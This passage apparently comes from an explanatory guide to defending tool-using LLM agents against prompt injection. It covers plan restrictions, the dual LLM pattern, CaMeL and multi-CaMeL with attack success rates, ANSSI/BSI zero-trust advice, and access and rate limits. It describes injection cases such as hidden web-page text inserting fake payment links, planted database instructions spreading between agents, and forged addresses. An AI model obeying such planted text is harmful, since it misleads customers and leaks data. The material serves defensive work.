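1. Fetch the tracking page for her order.
2. Send an email to her address, with the text still to be filled in.

The harness then allows these two calls and no others. White text on the page can't add a second email to a stranger, but it can change the wording of the planned email, for example by inserting a link to a fake payment page. If the plan doesn't specify the recipient, the white text can supply that too. The restriction also stops the agent from changing course. If the page shows that the courier has lost the parcel, the agent can report this but can't order a replacement, because the plan doesn't include that step.

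The programmer Simon Willison proposed a stricter separation in 2023, the dual LLM pattern. A privileged model can call tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. For the same parcel, the steps would be:

1. The privileged model reads the customer's request and asks for the tracking page.
2. An ordinary program, the orchestrator, fetches the page and stores it under the name `$PAGE`. The privileged model sees only the name.
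3. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to find the delivery date in `$PAGE`. The orchestrator stores the answer as `$DATE`.
4. The privileged model writes a call that emails the customer "Your parcel arrives on `$DATE`".
5. The orchestrator puts in the real value and sends the email.

The white text may take over the quarantined model completely, but that model can't call `send_email`. At worst it returns a false value for `$DATE`. The orchestrator can reject anything that isn't a date, which would block the fake link but not a wrong date. The privileged model also can't act on anything it hasn't read. If the page says the customer has to collect the parcel by Friday, she won't be told unless the privileged model requested that information.

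None of these three patterns deals fully with a dishonest customer, because all of them let the customer's message decide what the agent does. For a furniture retailer's support agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider that message the main risk. Besides the fixed list, they suggest removing the message from the conversation once the model has turned it into a request. Added text such as "and confirm that I get a 90% discount" then can't influence the model when it writes the reply, but the reply also can't address anything the customer mentioned that isn't in the request.

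### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) extends the dual LLM pattern. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It also labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each call, the interpreter applies the developer's policies, which can allow or deny the call based on these labels.

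The labels matter because an attacker can do harm without changing the plan. In one of Nikolaou and colleagues' examples, the program reads the messages in a chat channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's address in them, and sends Bob a message. An attacker could post their own address in the channel as Bob's new one. The program would then make the correct calls but send the message to the attacker. Because CaMeL has labelled the address as coming from the channel, a policy can block messages to it, but the same policy will also block them when the address is genuine.

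Later tests of CaMeL found strong security but a substantial loss of function. In *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, none of 629 attacks from AgentDojo succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL to their test, which may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) also reports that CaMeL blocked every attack with its policies switched on, but task completion fell sharply. With the policies off, some injections succeeded. In two of those cases, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran, so the fixed plan allowed almost any action.

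Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested whether CaMeL still protects a system in which agents delegate work to other agents. They used no policies, so they tested only CaMeL's fixed plans. In one demonstration, the user asks the system to send a summary of job applicants' details to Julie on Slack, a workplace chat service. One agent reads the database, another sends messages, and a third coordinates them. The database contains a planted instruction to email the details to an outside address.

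CaMeL keeps the planted text away from the privileged models of the first agent and the coordinator, so their plans don't change. But the coordinator's program inserts the summary, which contains the planted instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treats the request as coming from its user, so its privileged model reads the instruction and adds the email to its plan. The shop would have the same problem if its parcel agent passed notes to its refund agent.

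The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately, and the receiving agent's privileged model receives only the instructions. They compared the arrangements on 949 attacks per model, and the table shows the share that succeeded.

| Model | Without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
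| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Most of the average improvement comes from two older models. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that in other tests, attackers who adapt their messages have succeeded against every frontier model.

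On a separate set of professional tasks without attacks, CaMeL in each agent lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the loss from CaMeL in each agent was 13.4 points. One reason for the loss is that the privileged model has to write code to process a tool's result before anyone has seen the result. The researchers had to add a description of each tool's output format before CaMeL worked reasonably well. Stronger models seem to do this better, so the loss may keep shrinking. But some tasks don't suit a fixed plan. *Kairos* (2026), a paper on another defence, left CaMeL out of its test on open-ended tasks because CaMeL fixes its program before the task begins.

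A fixed plan also has an advantage that an ordinary agent lacks, because software can examine it before any tool runs. Nikolaou and colleagues built an extension that translates CaMeL's program into a diagram of its possible paths and checks each path against rules such as

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every path", and a tainted value is one that depends on an untrusted source. The rule is that the program must never send money if the recipient or the amount comes from text an attacker could have written. If some path breaks the rule, the extension rejects the plan and shows the model that path so the model can write a better plan. At the shop, this could prevent a half-finished task, where the agent promises a replacement by email and a policy then blocks the shipping order.

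The extension can also check that something will eventually happen, for example that every refund is followed by an entry in the accounts. Schneider's monitors can't enforce this because they have access only to the run so far. The check proves only that the entry is in the plan, and the accounting software may still be down when the plan runs. Rules about actual values, such as the price of a particular pot, can be checked only when the program runs. The extension simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

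### What ANSSI and BSI recommend

The French and German cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI and BSI, published a joint paper in 2025 on applying zero trust to systems built on language models. Under zero trust, no user or program gets access merely because it is already inside the organisation's network. A summary on ANSSI's website, *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), lists three of the paper's recommendations: limiting the system's access rights to what it needs, making its decisions transparent, and having people supervise critical decisions.

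According to an entry in a database of AI policies at the Universidad de los Andes, *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* sets out six principles: authentication and authorisation, restrictions on input and output, sandboxing, monitoring and control, threat intelligence, and awareness. Sandboxing means running a program in an environment cut off from everything it doesn't need. The paper doesn't prescribe particular technologies, so the shop would still have to decide what its refund service should check. Output restrictions are half of one principle, so a shop that relied on them alone would be ignoring most of the advice. BSI writes in a separate guide on hidden instructions that there is currently "no single bullet proof solution", as quoted in The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats*.

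### Doesn't a useful agent need broad access?

Many people want an agent because it can handle requests that nobody planned for. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) argues that least privilege is hard to achieve for general-purpose agents because their tasks vary widely and they pick their tools as they go. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues largely agree, and think these agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current language models. They recommend building agents for specific applications.

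A shop can often accept an agent with limited tools and permissions. Suppose 100 customers write each day, and the limited agent can help 80 of them. If an employee spends five minutes on each of the other 20 requests, they take an hour and 40 minutes a day. An agent with full access might save most of that time, but a single planted message could then put everything the shop owns at risk. The limits are much worse for a programmer, because an agent that can't run commands or install software can hardly test its own code and loses most of its value.

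A possible compromise is to change the agent's access with each task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends limiting an agent to what its current task needs and requiring explicit authorisation for anything more. The shop's harness could start each conversation with only `track_parcel`, then add `refund_item` for one order when the customer presses a button to report damage. The button is important because if the model chose which tools to add based on the conversation, planted text could cause it to add more. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* raises this concern about systems that base permissions on the wording of a request. NCC Group suggests also changing the available functions according to the data the model receives. The harness could withdraw the refund tool as soon as the agent opens an outside web page.

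Even perfectly chosen permissions can allow harmful actions. An agent permitted to refund broken items can refund an item that isn't broken if the customer lies or the model misreads her message. A fixed plan doesn't prevent this either. A false statement on the courier's page can still trigger a refund that the plan allows.

Limits cap the damage, and the shop can set the cap in advance without knowing how often its model fails. Suppose the refund service pays at most 80 euros per refund and 20 refunds a day. The agent can cost the shop at most 1,600 euros a day, even if an attacker controls every word the model writes. OWASP classes rate limits like this as a way to reduce damage rather than prevent it. The daily limit also means that the 21st customer with a broken mug has to wait until the next day or talk to an employee.

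A limit like this works for money because the shop can decide how much it can afford to lose, but it protects secrets poorly, since one email can reveal a patient's diagnosis. In joint guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners tell organisations to use such agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. Refunding mugs under a daily limit could reasonably count as low-risk, but a clinic's agent that reads medical records and sends emails could not.
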